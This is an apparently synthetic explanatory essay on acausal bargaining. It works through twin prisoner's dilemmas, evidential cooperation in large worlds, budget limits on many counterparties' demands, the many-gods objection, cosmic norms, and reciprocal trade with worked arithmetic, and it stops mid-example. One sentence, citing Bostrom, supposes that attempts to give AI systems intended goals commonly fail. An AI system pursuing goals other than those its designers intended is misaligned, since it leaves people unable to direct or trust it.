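# Acausal bargaining with limited resources: can one agent satisfy many counterparties?

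## How agents can bargain without contact, and how their demands can exceed the supply

Acausal bargaining is the attempt to reach terms of cooperation with agents one can neither affect nor contact, by reasoning about what they would do. The parties might live in regions of the universe too far apart for any signal to pass between them, and one party may not even know whether another exists. Each party works out which terms the others would accept, based on what it knows about how such agents decide, and then acts on those terms in its own region. The subject draws on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and on bargaining theory, the study of how parties divide the gains from a deal.

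Each agent controls a finite budget of resources. It may have very many counterparties, which are agents that would cooperate in exchange for something, and their combined demands can exceed the budget. Writers on the subject disagree about which counterparties should then get a share and how large a share.

### Two identical programs

The simplest case has two parties running the same program. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent plays against a "psychological twin". The two know that they reason in the same way, but they are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each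 receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) poses the same dilemma for an agent whose opponent has identical source code.

What the agent should do depends on the theory of rational choice it follows.

- Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The agent's act has no effect on her twin, and defecting is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects, the twin defects too, and each leaves with $1,000.
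- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates, so the agent cooperates.
- Functional decision theory recommends the best output for the decision procedure that both players run. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, and on this theory the agent treats her twin's choice in the same way and cooperates.
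- Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai set out in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, recommends the policy that the agent would have judged best before learning its own situation. It too favours cooperation with a twin, because one policy governs both players.

MacDermott and colleagues express the differences in notation. An evidential agent maximises E[U | D = d], its expected utility given the news that its decision D is d. A causal agent maximises E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" means an outside intervention that sets the decision and cuts its links to its usual causes. A functional agent intervenes on its whole decision rule and treats every other instance of that rule as changing with it. Updatelessness is a separate feature that means choosing the rule without conditioning on what one has observed. It does not produce cooperation by itself, because an updateless agent that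 otherwise follows causal decision theory still defects against its twin.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with a twin. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave behind an open box containing $1,000. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory advises, and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one. The review *On Functional Decision Theory* attributes the disagreement to different standards for judging behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, whereas on the standard view taking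 both boxes is rational even though most people who do it leave with $1,000.

A causal decision theorist has little reason to bargain acausally. As Oesterheld points out, such an agent would commit today to cooperating with copies made of it tomorrow, because the commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But it gains nothing by making such a commitment toward distant agents that already exist. The dispute over shares is therefore mostly among people who accept cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

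### From copies to strangers with other goals

Exact copies are a limiting case of correlated decision-makers. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose decisions are correlated, so that if one cooperates, the other does too with probability 0.8. If defection is matched with the same probability, then at Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs cooperating is worth $800,000 in expectation and defecting $201,000. The two choices break even at a match probability just above 50%, though only because the prize for joint cooperation is so large. In the same paper, a functional agent stops cooperating when its opponent does not share its decision function, as when the opponent is a causal agent.

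With more players, cooperation can make sense even when each pair of players' choices is more weakly correlated. Oesterheld adapts a game by Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of cooperation "superrationality". Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without conferring. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while answering D adds $5 to one's own. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. For an evidential reasoner, C is the better answer if choosing it raises the probability that each of the 19 others chooses C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

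Knowledge about the other players can destroy this arrangement. In one of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker with an excellent prediction record tells a player, before she posts her card, that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so an ordinary evidential agent defects, as does everyone else who hears a similar message. Agents that know little about one another are therefore in some ways better placed to cooperate than agents that know a lot. An updateless agent still cooperates after hearing the report, because a policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker said looked best beforehand.

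The last step is to let the goals differ. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can add 1 unit to her own goal, or 100 units to the goals of distant agents who also value art, science or happiness. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has more of it than she can use and could relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. Each faces the same abstract choice between pursuing her own goal and easily serving another's. If they reason alike, one's choice is evidence about the other's. The deal also requires each agent to care about what happens in places she will never reach, because otherwise she gains nothing from what the other does there.

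Oesterheld's proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, distinguishes it from acausal trade in the wider sense, where agents reach and enforce terms by simulating one another. He thinks humans might manage ECL, while trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. He also sees no principled line between the two, because an agent that tries to infer what a similar but non-identical agent would do is already trying to predict someone who is trying to predict it. The strength of the correlations between agents who merely resemble each other remains a matter of judgement. Oesterheld would not treat his own answer to Hofstadter's letter as nearly determining everyone else's.

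### Armstrong's rooms

Stuart Armstrong combined these ideas in a 2017 toy model, which Treutlein names as the most important work related to his own. There are N rooms, and room i holds an agent with probability pᵢ, the agent's existence probability. If the agent exists, it tries to maximize its utility function uᵢ, a numerical measure of how well its goals are met. It acts only inside its own room, where it may accept a lower uᵢ to raise uⱼ for an agent in another room j. The agents never meet, can't be sure that the others exist, and may not know N or one another's utility functions.

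A small example shows how a trade works here. Let the agent in room 1 be able to raise u₂ by 10 at a cost of 2 to u₁, and let the agent in room 2 be able to do the reverse. If both exist and both act, each gains 8. If the agent in room 1 gives only a 50% probability to there being anyone in room 2, her expected gain falls to 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, and below a probability of 20% she should keep her resources. (Where the size of the favours can vary, doubt also makes each agent offer less, an effect that Armstrong calls the double decrease.)

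Armstrong deliberately leaves several things out. He assumes that N is finite, though possibly large, because it is unclear how to rank outcomes across infinitely many disconnected places. He takes every utility function at face value, which avoids the problem of weighing one against another. He stipulates that a fair deal gives both sides the same benefit, each measured by its own utility function, instead of having them negotiate over the gains. He also rules out pre-existence deals, which are imagined agreements among all possible agents before it is settled which of them exist, so a maximiser of u₁ has no duty to raise u₂ merely because it might have been a maximiser of u₂.

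These simplifications are reasonable for studying whether trade can happen at all, but they remove the sources of the resource problem. If there are finitely many rooms and each demand is finite, total demand is also finite. Fixing the utility scales hides the rate of exchange between parties. Multiplying u₂ by ten leaves the second agent's preferences unchanged, yet an "equal benefit" then takes only a tenth as much real help. The stipulated split fixes in advance how much a counterparty may ask for. The ban on pre-existence deals excludes claims from agents that never come into being. Armstrong remarks that lifting the ban could turn acausal trade into something very different, with all agents maximising a single joint utility function.

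### The budget constraint

Armstrong counts the cost of a favour in the giver's own utility. To see how demands collide, it helps to give the agent an explicit budget R. Let sᵢ be the share that it spends on counterparty i, and k the amount that it keeps for its own goals. None of these can be negative, and

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N + k ≤ R.

A demand is the share of an agent's resources that a counterparty requires in return for cooperating. The two never communicate, so the agent has to infer that a counterparty of a certain kind would cooperate if agents in its own position devoted at least that share to the counterparty's goals, and would otherwise refuse.

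An agent with 100 units infers that three such counterparties exist. A demands 30 units, B demands 60 and C demands 90. The agent could satisfy any one of them, but together they demand 180, which is 80 more than it has. The only pair it can fully satisfy is A and B, which takes 90 units and leaves it with 10. A and C together would require 120, and B and C 150. If the agent insists on keeping 20, it cannot satisfy both A and B, and it cannot satisfy C at all.

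Small demands can also exceed the budget. If each counterparty wants a thousandth of the budget, or 0.1 units, the agent can satisfy at most 1,000 of them, and only by giving up everything. An agent that wants to keep half of its budget can satisfy only 500. In an infinite world with infinitely many counterparties, even a tiny fixed fraction for each adds up to more than the whole budget.

The inequality rests on the assumption that a unit spent on A's goals does nothing for B's, which is sometimes too pessimistic. In Oesterheld's example, a happy society that also produces art and science serves several sets of values with the same resources. But some goals do compete for the same matter, energy or time, and the inequality still applies to them.

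### What it means to satisfy a counterparty

If satisfying many counterparties means meeting every demand in full, an agent can do it only when the demands, plus what it intends to keep, fit within its budget. For A, B and C, the total exceeds the budget.

On a weaker reading, a deal satisfies the parties if each does better than it would with no deal. Treutlein defines a bargaining game by its players, the actions open to each, their utility functions and a disagreement point, which specifies what each player gets if no deal is made. The feasible set contains every combination of expected utilities that the players can jointly achieve. In these terms, a deal satisfies a player in the weaker sense if it lies in the feasible set and gives that player more than the disagreement point does.

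Treutlein illustrates this with a two-player case derived from Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on either player's goals. Each unit spent on Alice's goals adds 1 to her utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, which apply separately to each player's spending, so a player needs x²/2 units of resource to give him x units of utility. If each player spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 8 from her own spending and 3 from Bob's, for a total of 11, while Bob gets 2 from each player's spending, for a total of 4. Both gain, because the first units Alice spends on Bob's goals add far more to his utility than the last units he was spending on them himself.

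That deal is one of many that leave neither player worse off than the disagreement point, so this requirement alone doesn't determine which deal they should make. If each player spends the same amount on Bob's goals, any amount from 1.25 to 2.5 units meets it. At 1.25 units, Alice gets 12.5 and takes the whole gain, while Bob stays at 3.16. At 2.5 units, Bob gets about 4.47 and Alice stays at 10.

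The weaker reading can make a large difference to the agent with 100 units. If A, B and C would each benefit from any share above 10 units, the agent could leave all three better off by giving out slightly more than 30 units, although they demand a total of 180. They might still refuse, because a counterparty can insist on more than the minimum that would benefit it. The agent has to guess both amounts.

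Treutlein finds it unclear what the disagreement point in ECL should be, meaning the outcome without a compromise. In ordinary bargaining, everyone can see what happens after someone walks away, but in ECL the parties never negotiate directly. A natural candidate is that each party pursues its own goals. He also considers one in which players choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining position, which can yield quite different terms. A standard bargaining game also treats one player's refusal as the failure of the whole deal, whereas in ECL any subgroup could reach its own agreement, so the agent, A and B might settle on terms that leave C out.

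Neither reading addresses whether the agent owes a party anything, morally or rationally. C's willingness to cooperate for 90 units does not oblige the agent to give C 90 units, or any. Armstrong's agents owe nothing to a counterparty that gives nothing back. Others disagree, so a neutral word is useful. A claim is a demand treated as an input to a division rule, whether or not anything justifies it. The agent might owe A nothing even though it can easily supply A's 30 units, and it might owe something to all three parties without having enough to give them in full.

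### Four views on who gets a share

The most dismissive view is that the agent should meet none of the demands, because there are too many rival ones and its guesses about them are too unreliable. On a reciprocal view, which Armstrong builds into his rooms, only counterparties who give something in return get a share. Oesterheld argues that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, called a compromise utility function, so what each agent receives depends on its weight and on how much others must give up to help it. The most inclusive view is that even agents that never exist should be included, because an agent choosing before it knew which possible agents would be real would have agreed to provide for them.

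## The view that rival demands are too many and too uncertain to pay

An agent that takes the dismissive view, and so meets no demands, can still cooperate with a twin, because it knows what the twin is like. The agent knows only what it can deduce about a distant stranger from its general picture of the universe. There may be more possible strangers than atoms in the visible universe, so the agent cannot work out what each would do. For any counterparty that wants something done, there may also be another that wants it left undone.

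The way the agent learns about counterparties adds to the problem. Suppose somebody describes a civilisation that would reward the agent for building spirals. The description makes that civilisation easier to imagine without making it probable, and nobody has described the civilisations that hate spirals. Critics of acausal trade suspect that every persuasive example has countless rivals of this kind, and they compare the problem to the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager.

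### The many-gods objection

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a prudent person should try to believe in God even without sufficient evidence. If salvation is infinitely valuable and only believers receive it, then any nonzero chance of it gives belief an infinite expected value, while unbelief has a finite one. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way.

In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018), Craig Duncan works out how adding possible gods changes the expected values of belief and unbelief. If there might be a god who saves only Muslims, Islam also has infinite expected value, but unbelief still does not. If there might also be a god who saves only sceptics, unbelief has infinite expected value too. Duncan calls the "ambitious" version of the objection the one on which any chance of a sceptic-favouring god, however small, is enough to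 defeat the wager.

He thinks the ambitious version fails, and he explains why with two lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, of which one is white. The first ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and the second wins if someone draws the white one. With an infinite prize, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet it would be absurd to think them equally good. Probabilities must therefore still count. Duncan's remedy is to represent the value of salvation by an arbitrarily large finite number, H. Believing in a god who favours Christians is then better than not believing exactly when

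p_C − p_S > f/H,

where p_C is the probability of the Christian-favouring god, p_S that of the sceptic-favouring god, and f the expected worldly cost of belief. Since H is enormous, f/H is almost zero, and in practice the more probable god wins. A probability of 0.00002 against 0.00001 would be enough.

Duncan's own "modest" objection is that nobody can tell which god is more probable. Scripture is some evidence for the Christian-favouring god, though he considers it very weak. On the other side, a god who rewards unbelievers would be less unjust than one who rewards belief without evidence, because the wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient and unbelievers are therefore following the evidence. Duncan puts both probabilities at a small fraction of 1% at most and doubts that human judgement is fine enough to rank them.

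### When opposite demands cancel

The same reasoning applies to acausal demands. Let c be what it costs the agent to comply with a demand, and R the value to the agent of the reward. Let p be the probability that some counterparty gives the reward if the agent complies and withholds it otherwise, and p′ the probability that some counterparty does the opposite. (Both probabilities already allow for the chance that the counterparty does not exist.) Complying then has an expected value of pR − c and refusing has one of p′R, so complying is better by

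(p − p′)R − c.

Suppose that building spirals would use 1 of the agent's 100 units of resources, and that the reward is worth 1,000 units to it. If lovers and haters of spirals each have a probability of 2%, the expected rewards cancel and the agent loses 1 unit by building. Raising the reward to a million units changes nothing, because the two probabilities are still equal.

If the haters have a probability of only 1.5%, complying is worth 0.005 × 1,000 − 1 = 4 units. The agent breaks even when the gap between the probabilities is c/R, here a tenth of a percentage point. This is Duncan's condition with a smaller prize. A larger reward lowers the gap needed to justify complying, but the agent must then estimate the gap more precisely.

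The dismissive view needs one more step, because being unable to tell which probability is larger isn't the same as knowing that they are equal. If the gap could be anything from half a percentage point in favour of the lovers to half a point in favour of the haters, complying could be worth anything from +4 to −6 units. An agent that treats the two directions as equally likely gets an expected value of −1 and refuses. An agent that doesn't assign probabilities to the gap can't calculate an expected value, so it needs another principle, such as not accepting a sure loss for a benefit that might as easily be a harm. Duncan concludes only that the wager is indeterminate and so supports neither belief nor unbelief.

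### Why the demands may not cancel

An agent can't assume that p and p′ are equal just because it can imagine an opponent for every counterparty. The opponent must also be about as probable and have about as much to offer. Actual agents get their goals from evolution, culture and design, which are unlikely to produce a goal and its opposite equally often. Critch (2023) observes in *Acausal normalcy* that most species that exist want to exist. A demand to leave other civilisations alive should therefore have many more supporters than a demand to destroy them.

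Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, lists other ways goals might cluster. Advanced societies might converge on shared values once they can redesign themselves and take advice from AI. Attempts to give AI systems the intended goals might nearly always fail in the same way, leaving many civilisations with AI systems that have similar goals. Bostrom offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that they occur. If any of them does occur, some goals are common enough to stand out.

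A goal can matter even if probably no one holds it. If a goal has a 1-in-1,000 chance of arising at all, but would have a million holders if it did, its expected number of holders is 1,000. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* adds that acausal influence multiplies even slight evidence across a possibly infinite universe. The agent gives up resources only once, while the number of places where its act might be rewarded grows with the size of the universe, so even slight evidence could be worth acting on. But if the agent is wrong about which way the evidence points, a larger universe makes the error worse.

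Similarly, some defenders of Pascal hold that a person may leave exotic, bizarre or unappealing religions out of the wager, according to *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020). Duncan rules out one form of this reply, because someone with some evidence for a possibility can't give it zero probability by declaring that it isn't a live option for them. The acausal version is more promising because it can ignore a strange goal on the ground that few agents are likely to have it, which is at least an empirical question.

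An agent has reason to devote resources to a cluster of goals only if the goals are also specific enough to act on. Nearly all humans care about how they are governed, but an alien who knew only that would not know which government to set up for them. And if a goal is so common that the agent already shares it, the agent has reason to pursue it without a trade. The reply therefore works best for goals that are widespread, specific and different from the agent's own, and nobody has yet identified one with any confidence.

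### The cost of finding out

An agent could try to estimate the gap more accurately, but that uses up resources too. Suppose the agent thinks the gap is equally likely to be half a percentage point in either direction. Without further research, it refuses. If research revealed the true gap, the agent would comply half the time and gain 4 units each time it did, so the research is worth 2 units on average. If the research uses 3 units, the agent should refuse without doing it. Studying a hundred such demands would use 300 units, three times the agent's whole budget.

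Some critics think the real figures are far worse. They guess that at most 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ possible civilisations care about any particular act, a share too small to justify even a moment of computing time. Nobody has measured this, and the guess assumes that goals are spread very thinly, which is the point in dispute.

Simulation is the method that takes the most computation. If one civilisation simulates a second, which is simulating the first, the simulations nest forever. Critch argues that the two could instead write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which can be finite. He relies on Payor's Lemma, a result in logic with a six-line proof. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □x mean that x has a proof. By the lemma, if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then so is x. So if the members will all cooperate once they can prove that a proof of their cooperation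 would bring it about, they will all cooperate.

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agrees that abstract reasoning will usually replace simulation but is unconvinced by the use of proofs. The reviewer objects that searching for proofs is intractable and that nobody knows a natural way to extend proof-based results far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma.

There are ways to learn about many counterparties using fewer resources. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* points out that people predict one another's behaviour through ideas such as government, culture and economy, without simulating each person, and thinks the same could work for civilisations. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that someone who simulates a civilisation for entertainment or social science also learns who holds power there and what they value, and could sell that information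 to traders. Both approaches reduce the resources needed per counterparty, but they help more with common types than with the rare ones that make the list of possible demands so long.

### Following norms instead of paying individuals

Critch accepts much of the case against dealing with strangers one at a time, but he argues that an agent would do better to work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values and produce that than to ignore strangers altogether. Many counterparties would then reward the same act. He also imagines an acausal society, in which each civilisation has some influence over the norms that all of them follow. Civilisations could agree not to harm others, for example, or could refuse certain kinds of trade.

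An agent can gain from one act that satisfies many counterparties even when it would lose by meeting their demands separately. Suppose the 1,000 counterparties whose demands for 0.1 units each use up the agent's whole budget would each return only 0.02 units of benefit in expectation. Meeting their demands separately would use 100 units and return 20. If all 1,000 would give the same return for one norm that takes 5 units to follow, the agent gains 15. Opposed demands also matter less, because the agent looks for acts that very many agents favour and few oppose.

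Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, by which he means approaching a boundary only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. His examples include cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. He thinks a norm of asking before entering someone's home is much more likely to have cosmic support than a norm of copying each season's fashions. Similarly, a civilisation should get others' consent before visiting their planet or filling their region with copies of itself. Critch regards moral philosophy as a rough version of the search for such norms, since it asks which principles could be endorsed by all beings who reflect on how to behave.

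The reviewer finds the emphasis on boundaries plausible but far from clear, because Critch has produced little compelling mathematics to support it. Human moral thought may also be a poor guide to these norms. Most civilisations might detest logarithmic spirals for a reason unknown on Earth, and humans would then be breaking a norm without knowing it. It is also unclear whom the norms protect. Other civilisations might not consider humans advanced enough to count, or might hold humans' treatment of animals against them.

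*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) pursues the same idea through a coordination game. Participants try to give the same answer to a moral question by working out where a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge. They may use only widely shared knowledge, including what they know of the pressures that successful civilisations face. One critic in the discussion of *Schelling Goodness* replies that the answer depends on how someone divides up the question. A civilisation that robs outsiders might correctly predict that most would say stealing is bad. But it might find it more natural to ask separately about stealing from insiders and from outsiders, and expect a different answer to each. Different ways of stating a norm could then lead to rival demands again.

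### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom's proposal also replaces individual bargains with norms, but the agent has less say over their content. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entity or set of entities has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation or a god. Bostrom thinks some such host probably exists, and that humans would have prudential and moral reasons to respect its norms. He is mainly concerned with what kind of superintelligence humans should build, and he recommends one that would be a cooperative and modest "cosmic citizen".

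Critch suggests that civilisations should take time to decide which norms they endorse, and expects the norms to allow this. Bostrom recommends more deference. He thinks a cosmic citizen may have some legitimate influence over the norms, but doesn't get to decide how much. He lists possible voting schemes, such as one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, or extra votes for earlier or more powerful civilisations. He warns against insisting on whichever seems fairest.

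*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) questions how much practical guidance the host's norms provide, since nobody can follow norms without knowing what they are. The essay also argues that members of a more varied host would share fewer norms. Bostrom allows that the members might be uncoordinated or in open conflict. An agent that defers to the host therefore still has to estimate what unknown beings want, though it estimates one set of shared norms rather than a separate bargain with each being.

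### Whether norms escape the budget limit

A norm that only forbids something can avoid the problem of having too many counterparties to satisfy. An agent that leaves its neighbours alone gives up whatever it could have taken from them, and it gives up the same amount whether one distant counterparty values such restraint or a million do. The same is true of a norm to produce something that all the counterparties value, such as knowledge or the relief of suffering, provided that the same units of it satisfy them all.

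But complying with separate norms still draws on the same budget. Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms might let each citizen use some of its resources for its own purposes, which implies that the rest could go to complying with the norms. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* wonders whether life would count as normal if people spent most of their resources on acausal interactions.

Norms alone also don't satisfy counterparties that want different things. Suppose the agent with 100 units spends 5 on restraint and 40 on goods that everyone values. It has 55 left, which covers A's demand for 30 but not B's for 60 or C's for 90. If all three accept its good conduct as enough, the problem disappears. If they still want their own goals served, a norm could limit what each may ask for, but setting those limits would require weights for the parties or a rule for dividing the agent's resources.

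## The view that only counterparties who pay in return get a share

On the reciprocal view, an agent needs no norm to limit what a counterparty may ask for, because it compares each demand with what it expects to get back and refuses any that would leave it worse off. It still has too few resources to satisfy everyone, so it uses each unit where it expects the largest return.

### Expected return as a price

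Suppose the agent with 100 units values each unit it keeps at 1. A demands 30 units and would do something in return that is worth 50 to the agent. The agent thinks A is 90% likely to exist and reciprocate, so A's offer has an expected value of 45. B demands 60 units for a return worth 100, with a probability of 50%, so its offer has an expected value of 50. C demands 90 units for a return worth 150, with a probability of 80%, so its offer has an expected value of 120.

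The agent would lose 10 units by accepting B's offer, so it refuses B even if it has 60 units to spare. It would gain 15 units by dealing with A and 30 by dealing with C, but it doesn't have enough units for both. It therefore chooses C, and A gets nothing, although A asks for the least and is the most likely to reciprocate. If C would accept part of its demand and reduce its return in proportion, the agent would gain more by giving A its full demand and C the other 70 units, because A returns 1.5 for each unit and C only 1.33.

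The return a counterparty must offer to get a share also depends on what the others offer. If a fourth counterparty offered an expected return of 2 per unit for the whole budget, A and C would both get nothing, even though neither had changed.

### The double decrease

A, B and C each demanded a fixed amount. Armstrong's double decrease appears when agents can also choose how large a favour to do.

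In Treutlein's example, two agents can each raise the other's utility by giving up some of their own. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, any further small increase takes x units of its own utility per unit gained by the other. Raising the other's utility from zero to x therefore takes x²/2 in total, and the first small increases take almost nothing. Treutlein observes that this is typical of an agent that has so far pursued only its own goals, because small departures from its own optimum barely affect it. He credits the idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who called it "marginal charity".

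If both agents are sure to exist and reason alike, each can expect the other to do a favour as large as its own. An agent that does a favour of size x then gives up x²/2 and receives x. Its net gain, x − x²/2, is greatest at x = 1, where it gives up 1/2, receives 1 and gains 1/2.

Now let each agent give the other an existence probability of q. A favour of x brings in only qx in expectation, so the agent maximises

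qx − x²/2,

which is greatest at x = q. Each agent gives q and pays q²/2. It expects to receive q × q = q², for a net gain of q²/2.

| Existence probability q | Favour given | Cost | Expected return | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the probability cuts the gain to a quarter. The agent is less likely to receive a favour, and any favour it receives is smaller, because the other agent has the same doubts. Armstrong expects the same effect from anything else that makes a favour in return less likely, such as uncertainty about the other agent's goals or a risk that negotiations break down.

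The relevant probability is that the other agent exists given that the giver does. In *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms* (2017), Armstrong allows the existence of one agent to be correlated with the existence of the other. Suppose that each exists with a probability of 50%. If the two are independent, each does a favour of 0.5. If there is a 40% chance that both exist, then an agent that finds itself existing should put the other's probability at 80%, do a favour of 0.8 and expect a net gain of 0.32. If the two can never coexist, neither has any reason to give. (Agents that had settled their terms behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them existed, would avoid the double decrease, but the reciprocal view excludes such deals.)

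How steeply the gains fall depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Treutlein models two types of agent with different goals, spread over a very large number of universes. Each agent divides a fixed budget between its own type's goals and the other type's, and assigns some probability to any given agent being of the other type. He selects the terms with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If utility grows with the square root of resources, his formulas give each type a gain of 41% when that probability is 50%, but only 5% when it is 25%. If utility grows with the logarithm of resources and each agent has a billion units, the gain falls more gently, from 93% to 30%.

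The other type's share of the budget also depends on how utility grows with resources. If the other type has a probability of 25%, an agent spends 10% of its resources on it when utility grows with the square root of resources, and 25% when utility grows with the logarithm. An unlikely counterparty therefore gets a share equal to its probability in the logarithmic case and a much smaller share in the square-root case.

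### What changes when counterparties share one budget

Armstrong extends the example to n + 1 agents who are all sure to exist. Each agent raises the utility of each of the n others by 1 and loses 1/2 itself for each one it helps. It therefore loses n/2, receives n and gains n/2 overall, which is 5 with ten counterparties and 500 with a thousand. The gain grows even faster if the agent loses less utility by helping several counterparties together than by helping them one at a time.

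This extension assumes that the utility an agent loses by doing a favour for one counterparty doesn't depend on its favours for others. An agent that has already done 999 favours therefore loses almost no utility on the first part of the thousandth. That makes sense if each favour uses a different resource that the agent wasn't using, but not if they all draw on one budget. For example, an agent that can give up at most 100 units of utility can do only 200 favours if each takes half a unit.

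The following calculation is not Armstrong's, but it keeps his cost curve and applies it to everything the agent gives. Let S be the total amount by which an agent raises the others' utilities, at a cost of S²/2. Since the agents are all alike, each divides S equally and gives S/n to each of its n counterparties. It also receives S/n from each of them, or S in all. Its net gain is

S − S²/2,

which is greatest at S = 1, where it equals 1/2. The number of counterparties has dropped out. A single counterparty gets the full 1, ten get 0.1 each and a thousand get 0.001 each, while the agent's own gain stays at 1/2 however many join.

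If each counterparty exists with probability q, the agent expects to receive n × q × S/n = qS. The best total is then S = q and the gain is q²/2, the same as with two agents.

This matters because Armstrong suggests that there might be so many potential agents that plenty of trade happens despite all the obstacles. With separate costs, he could be right, because at an existence probability of 10% each counterparty adds 0.005, so a thousand add 5. With a shared cost, the agent gains 0.005 in total whether it has one counterparty or a thousand.

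A larger number of counterparties can still help an agent by giving it a better choice of whom to deal with. Suppose half of all agents exist with a probability of 90% and half with a probability of 10%. An agent that deals with everyone equally faces an average probability of 50% and gains 0.125. If the likely agents deal only with one another, each gains 0.405, and the unlikely agents get nothing from them.

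Most real cases probably lie between those where each counterparty's goal needs its own resources and those where the same resources serve every goal. In *Acausal trade: different utilities, different trades* (2017), Armstrong describes an agent that likes staples and another that likes green objects. Both can make green staples, so serving one goal takes almost no resources from the other. But two goals that are each compatible with a third may still conflict with each other. A staple can be green or blue, for example, but not both. Adding counterparties with new tastes will therefore eventually bring back the competition for resources.

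### Who goes without

Unusual agents do badly under this arrangement because they cannot advertise to distant agents, who can only estimate statistically which kinds of agent are likely to exist. An unusual agent might take its own existence as evidence that its kind is more common than it seemed, but only agents of the same kind have that evidence. Armstrong concludes that such an agent may find few partners beyond its own kind, and that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade.

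A counterparty must also have goals that others can work out. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Acausal trade*, goals can require such a complex mix of resources that an agent may not be able to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading. Armstrong therefore expects simple and popular goals to attract more trade than rare or complicated ones.

Some easily described goals are impossible to serve from a distance. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants as many named nodes as possible in a network where every node knows the name of every other. If a distant agent built a second network, its nodes wouldn't know the names in the first, so the favour would be worthless. Agents who care about average wellbeing are also hard to trade with, because making extra happy beings can lower the average. By contrast, an agent that wants to maximise a total can benefit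 from more of the desired thing anywhere.

Other agents are easy to predict and to help, but have nothing to offer in return. In Treutlein's model, this has the same effect as being unlikely to exist, since both reduce the return a trading partner can expect. A civilisation that everyone knows exists, but that controls almost nothing, gets about as much as a rich one that everyone thinks is very unlikely to exist.

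However, an agent can get its return from someone other than the agent it benefits. Treutlein points out that player 1 might benefit player 2, player 2 benefit player 3, and player 3 benefit player 1, even though none of them can directly return the benefit it receives. Such a circle allows larger gains than separate two-way deals, but its members have to maintain it without communicating, and a member that benefits nobody can more easily go unnoticed.

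Agents can also miss out because they disagree about fairness. In Treutlein's two-player case, suppose Alice thinks it unfair for each of them to spend more than 1.5 units on Bob's goals, while Bob thinks anything below 2 is unfair. They make no deal, even though both could gain from one. Armstrong expects the agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to join the largest trading networks. But these agents accept worse terms, so they profit less from each partner.

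Even parties that agree on the outcome can fail to reach it. Treutlein gives an example in which two players each aim at a deal worth 1 to both, which they can produce in several ways. The first player picks actions that yield 2 for itself and −1 for the second, which would produce the deal if the second player's actions yielded −1 for the first and 2 for itself. Instead, the second player picks actions that yield 0.5 for each. The totals are 2.5 and −0.5, so the second player would have been better off without a deal. Treutlein thinks such cases are unlikely in practice, partly because one way of producing the outcome will usually stand out as the simplest.

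### Advantage-only traders

An agent might help others because it has adopted a joint goal, even if this leaves it worse off by its own values. In one scheme Armstrong considers, agents maximise the sum of the utilities of whichever agents actually exist. He contrasts them with "advantage only" agents, which join a trading network only if they expect to gain from it after considering who is likely to be in it. For these agents, the disagreement point is no trade.

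The difference shows when one agent is much more likely to exist than the other. In an illustrative example that is not from Armstrong, the cost is still x²/2, a common agent exists with a probability of 90%, and a rare one exists, independently, with a probability of 30%. Under the joint scheme, each raises the other's utility until the marginal cost equals the other's probability of existing. The common agent gives 0.3 at a cost of 0.045, and the rare agent gives 0.9 at a cost of 0.405. Each expects to receive 0.27, so the common agent gains 0.225 and the rare agent loses 0.135.

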